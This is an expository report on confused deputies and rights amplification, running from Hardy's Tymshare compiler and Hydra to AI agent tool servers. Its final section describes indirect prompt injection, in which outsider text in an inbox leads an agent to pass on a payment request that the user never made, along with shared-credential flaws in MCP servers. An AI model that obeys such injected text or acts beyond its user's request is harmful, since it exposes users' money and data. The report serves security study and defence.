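# Confused Deputies and Rights Amplification: Accidental and Designed Growth of Authority

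## How a program can act with more authority than its caller

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that works on behalf of a caller and uses its own authority for a request that should have relied on the caller's. The name comes from Norm Hardy, an operating-system architect. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare overwrote a billing file because a user had typed that file's name. In the related case of rights amplification, system designers deliberately let a procedure that receives a reference to an object obtain more rights to the object than the reference carried. Hydra, an operating system that Carnegie-Mellon University built in the 1970s, relied on rights amplification, as did several later systems. In both cases a caller can cause an effect that it could not have caused alone, but designers intend this only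 in rights amplification.

### Rights and authority

Suppose Nora owns a file named "letter" on a shared computer. The computer has a spelling checker, which reads a document and writes a corrected copy to whatever file the user names. The checker also adds a line to a second file, "tally", so that the machine's operator can see how much the checker is used. Nora may read and write "letter", but she may not open "tally". The checker may write to "tally" to keep the count.

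A right, or permission, is an operation that a program may perform directly on an object, such as reading or writing a file. Authority covers every effect a program can bring about, either directly or through other programs. Users have both through the programs they run. Nora has no right to the file "tally", but she has some authority over it because the file grows by one line whenever she runs the checker, as the operator intended.

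Now suppose that Nora tells the checker to put the corrected copy in a file named "tally". If the checker opens that file and writes to it, it overwrites the old counts. Typing the name changed neither Nora's rights nor the checker's. Her authority over "tally" had extended beyond one line ever since the operator installed the checker, but a list of everyone's rights would not have shown it.

This distinction between permission and authority follows *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a dissertation on how separately written programs can cooperate safely. In Miller's example, Alice has permission to write a machine's password file. Bob does not, but he has permission to talk to Alice, and Alice writes into the file any text that Bob requests. Bob therefore has authority to write the password file. His authority depends on both the permissions and Alice's behaviour, so if Alice starts refusing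 his requests, he loses it even though no permission has changed.

The difficulty is that authority is much harder to work out than rights are. Anyone can read the current permissions off the system, but they are an unsafe guide, because they leave out indirect access. The thing one wants to know is the eventual authority, EA, meaning who will be able to affect what once all the programs have run. Miller considers it intractable to calculate, since it depends on what every program does. What a reviewer can calculate is a larger set that is sure to contain EA, and Miller describes two of these:

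EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

TA is the bound from topology alone. The reviewer follows the permissions from program to program and assumes that each program will pass along anything it can. This is easy and safe, but it rejects too much, including even a perfectly written spelling checker, because a path runs from Nora through the checker to "tally". BA, the bound from behaviour, takes into account what some of the programs actually do. A reviewer who has read a careful checker can conclude that the only thing Nora can do to "tally" is add lines. Any effect absent from BA is also absent from EA. Miller prefers BA as the smallest of these sets that is both safe and tractable, though using it requires somebody to read programs.

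Writers do not always use these terms this way. *Capability Myths Demolished*, an earlier paper by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, uses "authority" for a subject's ability to access a resource, without distinguishing direct from indirect access. In *Permity*, an August 2026 post to a mailing list on capability security, Nicol complained that "permission" and "authority" are nearly synonyms in ordinary English. Nicol describes authority as the effects an actor can actually cause, and permission as the effects a policy allows the actor to cause. This is a useful memory aid, but it is not quite Miller's distinction. The operator's policy surely allows Nora to add lines to "tally" by running the checker, but she has no permission, in Miller's sense, to write to the file.

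### Names, access lists and capabilities

Whether the checker makes this mistake depends a good deal on how the system records rights. Many systems attach an access list to each object, which records which users or programs may do what to it. The list on "letter" has an entry for Nora, and the list on "tally" has one for the checker.

An access list doesn't determine how a program designates, or indicates, the object it wants to use. Programs in such systems usually do this by name. The name carries no rights, so anybody can type "tally". When the checker asks to open a file of that name, the system checks the list for the requester's rights and grants or refuses the request. The request doesn't specify which authority to use. Miller and colleagues call authority of this kind ambient, and compare it to a building whose doors have no keys and open by themselves for anyone deemed worthy. Their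 example is the Unix call that opens a file, which succeeds or fails without the program presenting any credentials.

Ambient authority causes particular trouble for a deputy, a program that acts for a caller and also holds authority of its own, such as the spelling checker. The checker should write the corrected copy on Nora's authority and the count on the operator's, but it cannot tell the system which authority to use for each. A single request can therefore combine a file name from Nora with the operator's right to write to that file. Removing the checker's right to write to "tally" would not be sensible, because the checker needs that right for its ordinary work. Miller and colleagues make the same point about Hardy's compiler, which had only the access it was supposed to have but used it for the wrong purpose.

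A capability is an unforgeable reference that names an object and carries rights to it. *Dynamic protection structures* (Lampson, 1969) describes capabilities as names that the system protects, which programs can move around but cannot alter or make up. On a machine that uses capabilities, Nora would give the checker a capability for the output file instead of typing a name. She has no capability for "tally", so she cannot give the checker one. The checker holds its own capability for "tally" and uses it only for counting.

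A deputy can still be confused, because although the checker now has two references that can be kept apart, its programmer must keep them apart. Miller and colleagues warn that a program that tries every key it holds until one works can become confused even though the keys are distinct.

In this report, "capability" means a reference to an object, as it does in Hydra and in KeyKOS, a later capability operating system. The word has other meanings too. The so-called POSIX capabilities are a fixed set of flags for broad powers, such as changing the owner of any file on the system. In *Comparing capability systems*, an exchange from March 2026 (Karp and Miller, 2026), Miller still referred readers to the older paper for its separate models of what a capability is.

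### Why a type manager needs rights that its users lack

To support many useful objects, a capability system must sometimes let a program do more to an object than the program's reference to it allows. This makes the system harder to reason about.

Nora must be able to hold an electronic purse and pay from it, but she must not be able to write a new number into its balance. Some procedure must be able to write that number, or no payment could take place. A type manager is the set of procedures that alone may see and change the inside of objects of one type.

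The same need arises with ordinary objects such as file directories. *Protection in the Hydra Operating System* (Cohen and Jefferson, 1975) describes a directory that contains a list of capabilities for files and a map from each file's name to a position in the list. The directory's procedures rely on the map having a certain format. A user who could edit the map directly might leave a name pointing at the wrong position, and the procedures would then return the wrong file. Cohen and Jefferson conclude that ordinary users must not have the rights to access an object's internals, and that the type manager must be able to gain those rights when a user passes it the object.

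*The Hydra System*, a chapter in Levy's (1984) survey of capability machines, describes the manager's job. The manager creates an object and gives the user a capability that identifies the object but does not let the user open it. When the user later passes this capability back with a request, the manager must be able to access the object's contents. But the only capability Nora can pass lacks the rights that the procedure needs. If the procedure received only the rights carried by that capability, it could not change the balance any more than Nora can.

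So the rights have to increase somewhere between Nora's request and the procedure's work on the purse. Hydra's kernel adds them during the procedure call, using templates that the type manager controls. KeyKOS uses a secret token called a brand. In other designs, the manager seals an object when giving it out and unseals it when it comes back.

The manager could do without this mechanism by keeping a fully privileged capability for every purse in a private table and treating Nora's reference as a ticket to look up the right one. A participant in *"Rights Amplification" term alternate?*, a discussion on the forum of the Spritely Institute, which develops capability-based software, calls a scheme like this the "coat check pattern". The lookup is still amplification, because the manager uses a weak reference to obtain a strong one. It happens in the manager's own code instead of the kernel,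 and a reviewer still has to find it there.

*HYDRA* (Wulf, Cohen and colleagues, 1974), the paper that introduced the system, explains that a procedure may have greater freedom over an object than the caller who passed it, and that the caller has no way to obtain that freedom. Nora can have the payment procedure edit a balance, but only to move money that is really in her purse, and she never receives the right to edit the balance herself.

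The limit holds only if callers must enter the procedure at its beginning. A caller who could start it at an arbitrary line might skip the check that the purse contains enough. Lampson dealt with this problem in 1969 by allowing entry only through protected points, which he called gates. Each gate lets a caller do whatever the routine behind it does. Without gates, he noted, one program could induce another to damage objects that the second can access.

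The spelling checker and the purse can now stand side by side.

| | Rights of the program that acts | Rights of the caller | Authority of the caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checker writes Nora's copy over "tally" | Unchanged | Unchanged | Includes erasing the operator's counts |
| The purse manager makes a payment | Grow to cover the inside of the purse | Unchanged | Includes paying out what the purse contains |

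The first row shows accidental amplification, and the second shows designed amplification. Both labels are this report's own, not standard terms. In accidental amplification, a caller gains authority through a deputy although nobody wrote a step to grant it. In designed amplification, an explicit step that only chosen programs can perform adds rights. The label "accidental amplification" stretches the older term "amplification", because no program's rights grow in the first row.

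### Where the term comes from

The term "rights amplification" comes from the access-control literature of the 1970s. Cohen and Jefferson use it for Hydra's mechanism and cite 1973 work by Anita Jones, who wrote her doctoral thesis on protection at Carnegie-Mellon and co-wrote the 1974 Hydra paper. Miller reports in the Spritely thread that he took the term from that literature, and that Hardy said "synergy" instead. Miller finds "synergy" acceptable but prefers "amplification" because it pairs with "attenuation", as it does in electronics. "Attenuation" is the usual word for passing on less authority than one has.

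The thread began because Alan Karp, another capability researcher, had noticed that newcomers tend to take "rights amplification" to mean strengthening a single capability. Capability researchers use the term for something that involves at least two. The participants give a can and a can opener as the traditional example, and an encrypted file and the object that decrypts it as a more practical one. Someone else objected that the phrase sounds too much like "privilege escalation", which is a kind of attack.

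Miller defines amplification more exactly in the thread. Suppose holding x gives a program the authority X, holding y gives it Y, and somebody combines x and y into a new object z. In most useful combinations, the authority from holding z lies within X ∪ Y, and often the purpose is to make it smaller. Amplification is the case in which z gives some authority outside X ∪ Y. With the purse, Nora's reference permits payments, and the manager's means of opening purses is useless without a purse, but somebody with both can set the balance. Miller concedes that "authority amplification" would have been a better name, and reserves "permissions amplification" for mechanisms that depend on the identity of objects and not on their behaviour. This report keeps the older term, "rights amplification", because the Hydra papers use it.

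In the same post, Miller claims that confused deputies arise inadvertently in object-capability systems only from amplification, so programmers need to guard against this extra hazard only when they amplify. Suppose that a shop gives its customers a capability that permits only deposits into the shop's purse. If the manager opens every purse that a caller passes to it, without checking what the caller's capability allows, a customer could withdraw money from the shop's purse. The manager adds rights by design, but its programmer did not intend to allow the theft. In Hydra, a procedure can prevent this by requiring a particular right in the caller's capability before it proceeds, though the programmer has to remember to include the requirement. Cohen and Jefferson give the example of a file that many users may read but only one may write.

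A reviewer may be able to check a designed amplification step, but design alone therefore doesn't make the step safe. A system is auditable if a reviewer can find every place where authority grows and determine how far it can grow there. To audit the spelling checker, a reviewer must examine every line that opens a file under a name from the user, and every file that the checker has the right to write. To audit the purse, a reviewer may need to read only the manager's procedures, provided that no other program can open a purse. Which properties of an amplification step make this check possible, and how much code must a reviewer read before relying on the result?

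## Hardy's compiler and the lost billing file

The example of the spelling checker that overwrote "tally" is a simplified version of a real accident at Tymshare in about 1977. Hardy published his account eleven years later and called it a nearly true story because he had changed some inessential details. By then he was senior architect at Key Logic, the company behind KeyKOS, and he said the accident had convinced him that capabilities were necessary.

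### What happened at Tymshare

Tymshare sold time on shared computers, and its operating system protected files much as Unix does. It offered customers a compiler, (SYSX)FORT, which was stored in the directory SYSX. A customer ran the compiler by typing "RUN (SYSX)FORT" and could also name a file to receive debugging output.

Hardy and his colleagues wanted statistics on which features of the programming language people used. They changed the compiler to write these statistics to a file called (SYSX)STAT, whose name they hard-coded. To let the compiler write there, they marked the file containing it with a "home files license". The operating system let any program with this license write files in its own home directory, which for the compiler was SYSX.

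Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory, in (SYSX)BILL. A customer learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing, and the operating system granted the request because the compiler had a home files license. The compiler then overwrote the billing records with debugging information, and Tymshare lost them. Hardy does not say whether the customer meant any harm.

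Later versions of the story often have the compiler itself update the billing file, as in lecture slides from the University of Texas. In Hardy's account, the compiler needed to write only to STAT, not BILL, but its license covered the whole directory. A narrower license would have saved the billing records, but Hardy points out that STAT needs protection too. Under any license that let the compiler record statistics, a customer who typed "(SYSX)STAT" would have destroyed them.

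### How correct code became wrong

Hardy doesn't blame the debugging-output code, which was correct when its programmer wrote it. At that time the compiler had only the customer's authority, so customers could send the output only to files they could already write to. Although nobody had edited the code, it became wrong when Hardy's group added the license.

This makes the fault very hard to find by review. A reviewer comparing the old compiler with the new one would have seen harmless new code for recording statistics and no change in the code that later did the damage. The license was a mark on a file, and it gave the compiler more authority everywhere it opened a file for writing. Hardy notes that discovering the problem would have required examining all of those places. Even then, it was not clear what to do about them.

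Hardy saw the underlying problem as the compiler running with authority from two sources. It got the customer's authority when the customer ran it, and Tymshare's from the license. The programmers meant the compiler to use the license for the statistics and the customer's authority for the debugging output. But both authorities were ambient, so the compiler could not indicate which one it was using.

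In *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (Miller, 2026), a mailing-list thread about a chatbot's explanation of the term, Karp complains that the usual advice assumes the deputy has a bug that makes it open the wrong file. He prefers to define a confused deputy as a program that "uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else". By this definition, writing the statistics to STAT was safe because the compiler's own code named that file, but writing to BILL was unsafe because the customer named it.

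### The repairs that Hardy considered

The compiler could check the output file's name and refuse any file outside the customer's own directory. This would protect both BILL and STAT, but it would also stop customers from sending output to other directories, which they had good reasons to do.

A narrower check would refuse only files in SYSX. Hardy points out that the name "SYSX" did not exist when the programmer wrote the output code, so the programmer could not have included it. Somebody with legitimate access to SYSX might also want debugging output there. The check should depend on whether this customer may write to the file, not on where the file is. Refusing only the name "(SYSX)BILL" would be worse, because SYSX contained other sensitive files, and somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

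The compiler could instead look up the customer's permissions before opening the file. Hardy does not discuss this option, but Karp objects to it in the 2026 thread because, in many settings, a deputy that learns what a requester may access violates policy or even the law. He gives HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, as an example.

Tymshare also tried to refine the operating system's rules for opening files. Every clause that allowed a new category of access created security holes in previously secure programs, and every restriction broke other programs that legitimately needed access. When Hardy last wrote out the conditions for opening a file, he needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

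More operators would not have helped. Hardy leaves it as an exercise for the reader to show that access lists don't solve the problem. One case that shows this is a customer naming STAT as the file for debugging output. The compiler then asks to write to STAT twice, once for the statistics and once for the debugging output. The program, customer, file and operation are the same both times, so any rule based on these facts must treat both requests alike. Granting them puts debugging output in the statistics file, while refusing them leaves Tymshare without statistics. Allowing the compiler only to append to STAT would preserve the old figures but still mix the customer's debugging output with the statistics.

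Tyler Close's *ACLs Don't* (HP Laboratories, 2009) argues that access lists cannot give correct decisions when more than two parties interact, because the information needed is lost between messages. At Tymshare, nothing in the compiler's request showed that the file name had come from the customer. Close finds the same error behind cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in.

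Tymshare's last repair was a system call to "switch hats", which let the compiler specify whether to use its license or the customer's authority before opening a file. The compiler would choose the customer's authority for the debugging output, and the operating system would then refuse to open BILL or STAT. This stops the attack, provided that the programmer selects the right hat everywhere the compiler opens a file. Java's privileged blocks are a later form of the same idea.

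But the repair was hard to extend. Some of Tymshare's applications soon needed more than two authorities. A program that reads one customer's data, writes to another customer's file and keeps a log for the operator would need three. The system also had ways of granting authority over things other than files, and Hardy saw no obvious way to extend the call to them. The changes were spread across the operating system, and he would have preferred to keep them in one place.

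### The same run with two capabilities

Hardy thought the design was poor because it used one mechanism to tell the compiler which file to write and a separate one to authorise the writing. A capability does both. On a capability system, the run would go like this:

1. The staff who install the compiler give it a capability to write to STAT. It has no home files license.
2. The customer picks a file that she may write to, and the command that starts the compiler passes along a capability for that file.
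3. The compiler writes the debugging output using the customer's capability.
4. The compiler writes the statistics using its own capability.

To attack the billing records, the customer would need to pass a capability for BILL in step 2, but she doesn't have one and cannot make one. If she passes the text "(SYSX)BILL" instead, nothing happens, because this compiler never turns text into an open file. She cannot send the output to STAT either, because she has no way to refer to the compiler's capability for it. The system does not need a check to refuse the attack, since she cannot make a request that expresses it.

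The difficulties with the earlier repairs also disappear. A staff member with access to SYSX can pass the compiler a capability for a file there, and the compiler will write to it. A program that works for three parties holds capabilities from all three. The reviewer's task is also smaller. She must still check that the compiler uses the right capability for each write, but a mistake can damage only STAT and the file the customer supplied.

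Unix allows a version of this. When a program opens a file, it receives a file descriptor, a number that stands for the open file and for permission to read it, write it or both. Another program cannot gain access by guessing the number. The Texas slides describe a small launcher that opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler. The launcher has only limited authority. The compiler must give up its general power to open files by name, or the old attack remains possible.

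Names are harder to avoid in a compiler than this example suggests. Karp asked in the 2026 thread how Hardy's compiler gets permission to read the source program and write the compiled one. Matt Rice, another participant, replied that he didn't think Hardy had described this, and that the files given to a compiler usually refer to other files by name. If a customer's program includes a file called "tables", something has to find that file. The customer could pass a capability for one of her own directories and let the compiler look up names only there. That would keep BILL safe, but the compiler would again be turning names into files, which Hardy's example had avoided.

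Hardy had expected capabilities to take up most of the system's storage, but he reports that his group's capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, because capabilities replaced so many special mechanisms. He also says they performed very well. He gives no measurements, and his company had built one of the systems he praises. He warns that some designers who added capabilities to a traditional system got the disadvantages of both approaches.

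### What capabilities do not prevent

In July 2026 Karp asked other capability researchers whether anyone had proved that confused-deputy attacks are impossible in a capability system. Within the hour, William Leslie replied in the thread, *Confused deputy* (Karp, 2026), with a counterexample in which a deputy puts its capabilities in a table and lets the client choose one. Suppose Hardy's compiler kept capabilities for STAT and BILL in such a table, under those labels, and accepted a label as the destination for debugging output. A customer could type "BILL" and destroy the records again.

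Miller replied that a deputy is safe if others can tell it which object to use only by passing it a capability. He considers this requirement too strict for much ordinary code, most of which is not vulnerable even though this argument cannot prove it safe. His rule of thumb is that a deputy without rights amplification is probably safe, which is a more cautious form of his claim in the Spritely thread.

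Ten years earlier, Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, had given what they believed to be the first formal definition of freedom from these attacks. They use a small programming language in which each memory cell has an owner, and a program may write to a cell only if it runs with authority at least as high as the owner's. An adversary can fill a slot in the deputy's program with any code, which runs with the adversary's own low authority.

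The deputy's program is free from confused-deputy attacks if, for any adversary code that runs to completion and any cell that the adversary wants to change, at least one of these conditions holds at the end:

- **No adversary control.** Any other code in the slot would have left the same value in the cell.
- **Direct adversary write.** Some code running alone, with only the adversary's authority, could have left that value in the cell.

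An attack is a run in which both conditions fail. If the first held, the adversary would have made no difference to the cell, and if the second held, the adversary would not have needed a deputy. The loss of the billing records was an attack by this definition, because a different request would have left BILL with different contents and the customer could not have written to BILL without the compiler.

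Rajani and colleagues show that capabilities stop their version of the compiler attack, in which the adversary passes the deputy a reference to a protected cell. But capabilities don't stop the following program. The adversary may write to cell *a* but not to cell *b*, and the deputy runs one line:

b := contents of a

The deputy copies whatever value the adversary puts in *a*, such as 41 or 42, into *b*. This is an attack because it lets the adversary control *b*, which it could not have written to directly. The adversary needs no capability for *b* because the deputy uses its own, exactly where its programmer told it to. Rajani and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, in which text that an attacker sends to a website changes what the site does to its database.

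They describe two more attacks that capabilities do not prevent. In one, the adversary sets a true-or-false value, and the deputy writes either 41 or 42 to a protected cell depending on that value. In the other, a cell that the adversary may write to contains a capability for a protected cell when the program starts. The deputy reads that capability and uses it to write a value the adversary chose.

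They also tested two systems that track where each value came from. Both label each value by its least trusted source and check the label before writing to a protected cell. The simpler system follows values as the program copies them. The full system also accounts for the conditions that decide which branch of the program runs.

| What the adversary controls | Do access checks stop it? | Do capabilities? | Does tracking copied values? | Does tracking copies and branches? |
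|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which cell the deputy writes to, by passing a reference | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The value that the deputy copies | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The branch that the deputy takes | No | No | No | Yes |
| The value written through a capability already in memory | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Full tracking stops every attack that can occur in this small language, but it also blocks harmless programs. One of the paper's examples has no adversary, but full tracking halts it because the value in a less trusted cell determines which of two numbers goes into a more trusted one. Full tracking also has considerably more runtime overhead than the simpler kind.

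Whether these results contradict Hardy depends on what counts as a confused deputy. By Karp's definition, the one-line program above is not an example, because the deputy's programmer chose *b* and the adversary chose only what to put there. Rajani and colleagues call this "implicit designation", which stretches the meaning of "designation", and many programmers would call it a failure to check input. Leslie's table, however, is an example even in Karp's narrow sense, because the client chooses the object and the deputy supplies the authority.

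Definitions can also be too broad. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a paper on how authority passes through distributed systems, defines a confused deputy by four conditions: the user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result. Hardy's case satisfies all four, but so does every ordinary run of the compiler, since the customer cannot write to STAT and the compiler writes there because the customer ran it.

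Rajani and colleagues face the same problem, because customers' programs legitimately affect the statistics and the bills. They let a programmer mark a step as endorsed, meaning that the deputy is intended to act on the adversary's input there. The definition then applies only to the stretches of the program that contain no endorsed step. In their compiler, the programmer endorses the step that calculates the charge from the customer's source program and records it. Their proofs do not show that the charge is right, so a reviewer still has to read that step.

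With endorsement, capabilities can prevent all the attacks under two conditions. Outside the endorsed steps, the deputy's code must contain no capability for a cell that the adversary wants but cannot write, and memory must contain no such capability at the start. Rajani and colleagues admit that these restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. A deputy exists to use authority that its callers lack, and under these restrictions it can do so almost only in endorsed steps.

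More recent work looks for protection that requires less work from the programmer. *Type-Confusion Security* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers a service that exchanges digital tokens. A customer passes the service a reference to the customer's payment function, and the service calls it to collect the money. An attacker instead passes a reference to the service's payment function, so the service pays when it should collect. These references are not capabilities in this report's sense, because anyone may call any function and holding a reference grants no authority.

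Their solution resembles an automatic version of switching hats. When the service calls a function through a reference that came from outside, it passes a label marking the call as untrusted. The service's own payment function accepts only trusted calls, so it rejects this one. Ren and colleagues prove that no attacker can get past this check if the service's code passes their type checker, and they verified the proof in the proof assistant Lean. Their definition of an attack covers calls that a function should not accept, which is narrower than a definition based on control over the final contents of a cell.

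Gallo (2026), in *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis*, proposes a stricter rule, under which an ordinary step in a computation may never have more authority than the step that caused it. If C(q) is the authority carried by a customer's request *q*, and *e* is an effect that follows from it through ordinary steps, then:

C(e) ⊆ C(q)

The customer's request carries no authority over BILL, so nothing that follows from it by ordinary steps can write there. The proof is short because the rule already contains most of the conclusion. It applies only if the system records every relevant cause. The rule also forbids the compiler's harmless entry in STAT, over which the customer has no authority either. Gallo requires a separate, explicitly authorised step to add such authority. Tymshare's programmers would have had to mark the writing of the statistics as an exception, and that exception would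 have given no authority to the code that wrote the debugging output.

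## AI agent tools that use their own broad credentials

The license on Tymshare's compiler let any customer direct authority that belonged to Tymshare. Many companies now connect AI agents to their business software in much the same way. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions, such as searching a mailbox or refunding a payment. The model only produces text. When that text contains a request for an action, ordinary software passes the request to a tool, which carries it out and returns the result to the model as text.

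A tool server is a program that offers such tools to agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a common standard for connecting agents to tool servers. Under MCP, a server lists its tools and their arguments. The agent application, which acts as the client, calls a tool by sending its name and argument values. The server usually holds a credential for the software its tools use. This is often a token, a string of characters that a service issues and later accepts as proof of what the bearer may do.

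### Alice asks for a ticket in project B

Suppose a company tracks its work in a ticketing system that sorts tickets into projects. Alice may read only project A. The IT staff set up a tool server so that employees can ask their agents about tickets. The server has a tool that takes a ticket number and returns the ticket. The ticketing system requires a token with every request, so the staff give the server a single administrator token, since it works for everybody and they have to install it only once.

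Alice asks her agent why a delivery is late. The agent finds the ticket number B-17 in an old message and asks the tool for that ticket.

| Hop | Credential | What the receiver checks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice to her agent | Alice's company login | That she works there | Accepted |
| Agent to tool server | A token issued to Alice for this server | That she may use the server | Accepted |
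| Tool server to ticketing system | The administrator token | That the administrator may read B-17 | Accepted |
| Ticket back to Alice | None | Nothing | Alice reads B-17 |

All three checks give the right answer, but none of them tests whether Alice may read project B. Only the ticketing system has that information, and the request it receives looks like an administrator's, so it will log that the administrator opened B-17.

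Alice's authority exceeds her rights at the third hop, where the tool server attaches the administrator token to a ticket number from her agent. As with the spelling checker, though, she had this authority before she used it. Her authority grew when the staff installed the token and let her use the server, and the ticketing system's access list doesn't show it. A reviewer who reads the tool's code will find only a short function that fetches a ticket by its number. The fault is in the server's configuration, because the same function would be harmless if each employee ran her own copy with her own token.

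*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a definition that fits this case. If R is the set of permitted pairs of a subject and a resource, a confused deputy occurs when an agent's action reaches a resource for which:

(user, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R

In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee isn't allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, because it also does administrative work. Alice's request for B-17 meets both conditions if the tool server takes the agent's place. Like the definition in *Proof-of-Continuity*, this definition also covers harmless work, such as adding a line to a usage log that Alice isn't allowed to open. Karp's narrower definition separates the request from the log entry, because Alice's agent supplied the number B-17, while the server's own code names the log.

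### One service account for many callers

A service account belongs to a program, not a person. In the ticketing example, the tool server uses one service account for every employee, just as the compiler used one license for every customer. The tool server at least identifies Alice as the caller, which many real servers do not do.

*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this weakness "caller identity confusion". Some of the servers studied check nothing. Many have a user log in once, then use the resulting access for every later call, whoever sends it. Fewer tie the access to one caller and require new authorisation for any other. Huang and colleagues think developers let servers reuse access because they cannot rely on a language model to pass along the user's identity. The model is often another company's service and may keep no record between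 calls.

They describe two servers that log in at startup with powerful credentials and reuse them for every call. One holds a token for Slack, a workplace messaging service, and the other holds credentials for an organisation's Amazon cloud account. Anyone who can reach the Slack server can read and post messages through it, and anyone who can reach the other can query data about the organisation's cloud use. The caller never sees the credential, but because it is valid, Slack and Amazon cannot tell these calls from ordinary ones. The account describes what a caller could do, not an actual theft. The fix is to identify the caller on each call and check what that caller may do.

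In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a server that exposed a company's customer records on the internet. The company had intended it for internal use but had not required a login. Because the server had access to the records, anyone who could connect to it could query more than 5,000 of them, including names, telephone numbers and home or business addresses. Zhou and colleagues reported the problem to the company and obtained a public vulnerability number, CVE-2025-61510. Adding a login would shut out strangers. But unless the server also checked what each employee may see, any employee who logged in could read everything, as with the ticketing server.

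The same fault sometimes occurs with a second agent in place of the tool server. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission and sends a request to another agent that has it. The second agent accepts the request as a legitimate instruction. According to the paper, language models are especially prone to this because their developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever sends a prompt.

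How common are shared credentials? *From REST to MCP* (2025) comes closest to an answer. It examined 87 tool servers that sit in front of ordinary web services and recorded how they authenticate:

- 48.3 per cent use an API key, a fixed string that a service issues to a customer or a program.
- 17.2 per cent use a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it.
- 10.3 per cent use OAuth 2.0, a standard by which a user can let an application act on her account without giving it her password.

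These figures don't show how broad each credential is. An API key can belong to Alice alone, and an administrator can approve an OAuth token that covers every project. But everyone who uses a server with one fixed key in its configuration shares that key. Only 26.4 per cent of the servers let the person who installs them choose which tools to offer, so most expose every tool by default.

Other studies measure how clients log in to tool servers, not what credentials the servers hold. Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live servers that clients can reach over a network. Of these, 40.55 per cent required no login, 29.00 per cent used a fixed token or key, and 30.45 per cent used OAuth. In a random sample of the servers without a login, most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 380 of 414 servers (91.8 per cent) lacked OAuth, against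 about 70 per cent in Zhou and colleagues' study. It also found 687 tools, across a pool of 640 servers, that let anyone run operating-system commands without a login. Anyone who calls such a tool gains the authority of the server's process on that machine.

Huang and colleagues examined code instead of live servers. They judged 2,846 of 6,137 open-source projects insecure, or 46.4 per cent. Their breakdown seems to cover only about 5,400 projects, judging by its percentages, which would put the share nearer 53 per cent. Either figure probably overstates the danger, because a server that runs on Alice's laptop, and that only her agent can reach, may need no check on who is calling. The researchers also found that 8 of 87 popular projects had flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server. The developers of one had already fixed the flaw in their latest release.

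### Alice's credentials and a stranger's instructions

The company could replace the administrator token with one that Alice has approved and that covers only what she may read. The ticketing system would then refuse her request for B-17. This would not help when the agent holds the right person's credentials but follows someone else's instructions.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes such a case. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text from an outsider requesting a payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user asked only for a summary. The second agent calls a payment tool with a valid credential, and the tool pays. The payment service can determine whose credential it received but not that an outsider's text prompted the payment.

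In indirect prompt injection, an attacker with no access to the agent places text where the agent will read it, and the model treats the text as an instruction. The two-condition definition doesn't cover this attack. If the user has the right to make payments, the first condition isn't met and the payment looks legitimate, even though the attacker, who never logged in, has no such right.

| | Shared service account | The user's own credentials |
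|---|---|---|
| Whose authority the tool applies | The administrator's | The user's |
| Who steers it | Any user of the server | Whoever wrote text that the agent reads |
| Whose rights should have set the limit | The user's | The writer's |
| Effect of switching to the user's own token | Stops the request for B-17 | None, since the agent already has it |

The possible damage in the second case depends on how much the user may do. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, work this out for a service that stores the data of many customers, called tenants, in one database. Each request names a tenant, and the service checks that the user is entitled to that tenant's data. If *E(p)* is the set of tenants that user *p* may read, then an attacker who steers the user's agent can reach:

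Reachable(p) = the union of Rows(t) over every tenant t in E(p)

The check works properly each time, but it allows everything in *E(p)*, including tenants unrelated to the user's task. In the system that Baig and colleagues studied, this set is small for most users, but a few operators manage a whole portfolio of properties. A stranger's text could direct such an operator's agent to any of those properties.

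### Why a language model mixes principals

A principal is a party on whose authority a request is made. Switching hats worked at Tymshare because the programmers knew which lines of the compiler served the customer and which served Tymshare. An agent's programmers can't divide their code by principal in this way, because their software joins the company's instructions, Alice's question and the text of a ticket into one sequence, and the model produces its next request from all of it.

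In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that programmers have a reliable defence against SQL injection. A parameterised query fixes the database command first and passes the user's text separately, so the database never interprets that text as a command. But a language model has no separate place for data. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote each part.

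He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can train it to prioritize certain instructions, mark outside text as data, or scan for suspicious phrases. He expects these measures to make attacks harder but not impossible, and he advises against using a language model in systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He also recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent that reads email from strangers would then have no access to the payment tool. The rule is safe but restrictive, since Alice may want an agent that reads a supplier's invoice and then pays it. Later designs, which track where each piece of text came from, are meant to remove fewer privileges.

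Baig and colleagues call a deputy "stochastic" when it meets three conditions. It holds more authority than the current request needs and selects which part to use. Its selection can differ between runs on the same input, with no guarantee of correctness. It receives instructions and data through a single channel. Baig and colleagues point out that testing cannot prove such a deputy safe, because a series of successful tests only puts an upper bound on how often it is likely to fail.

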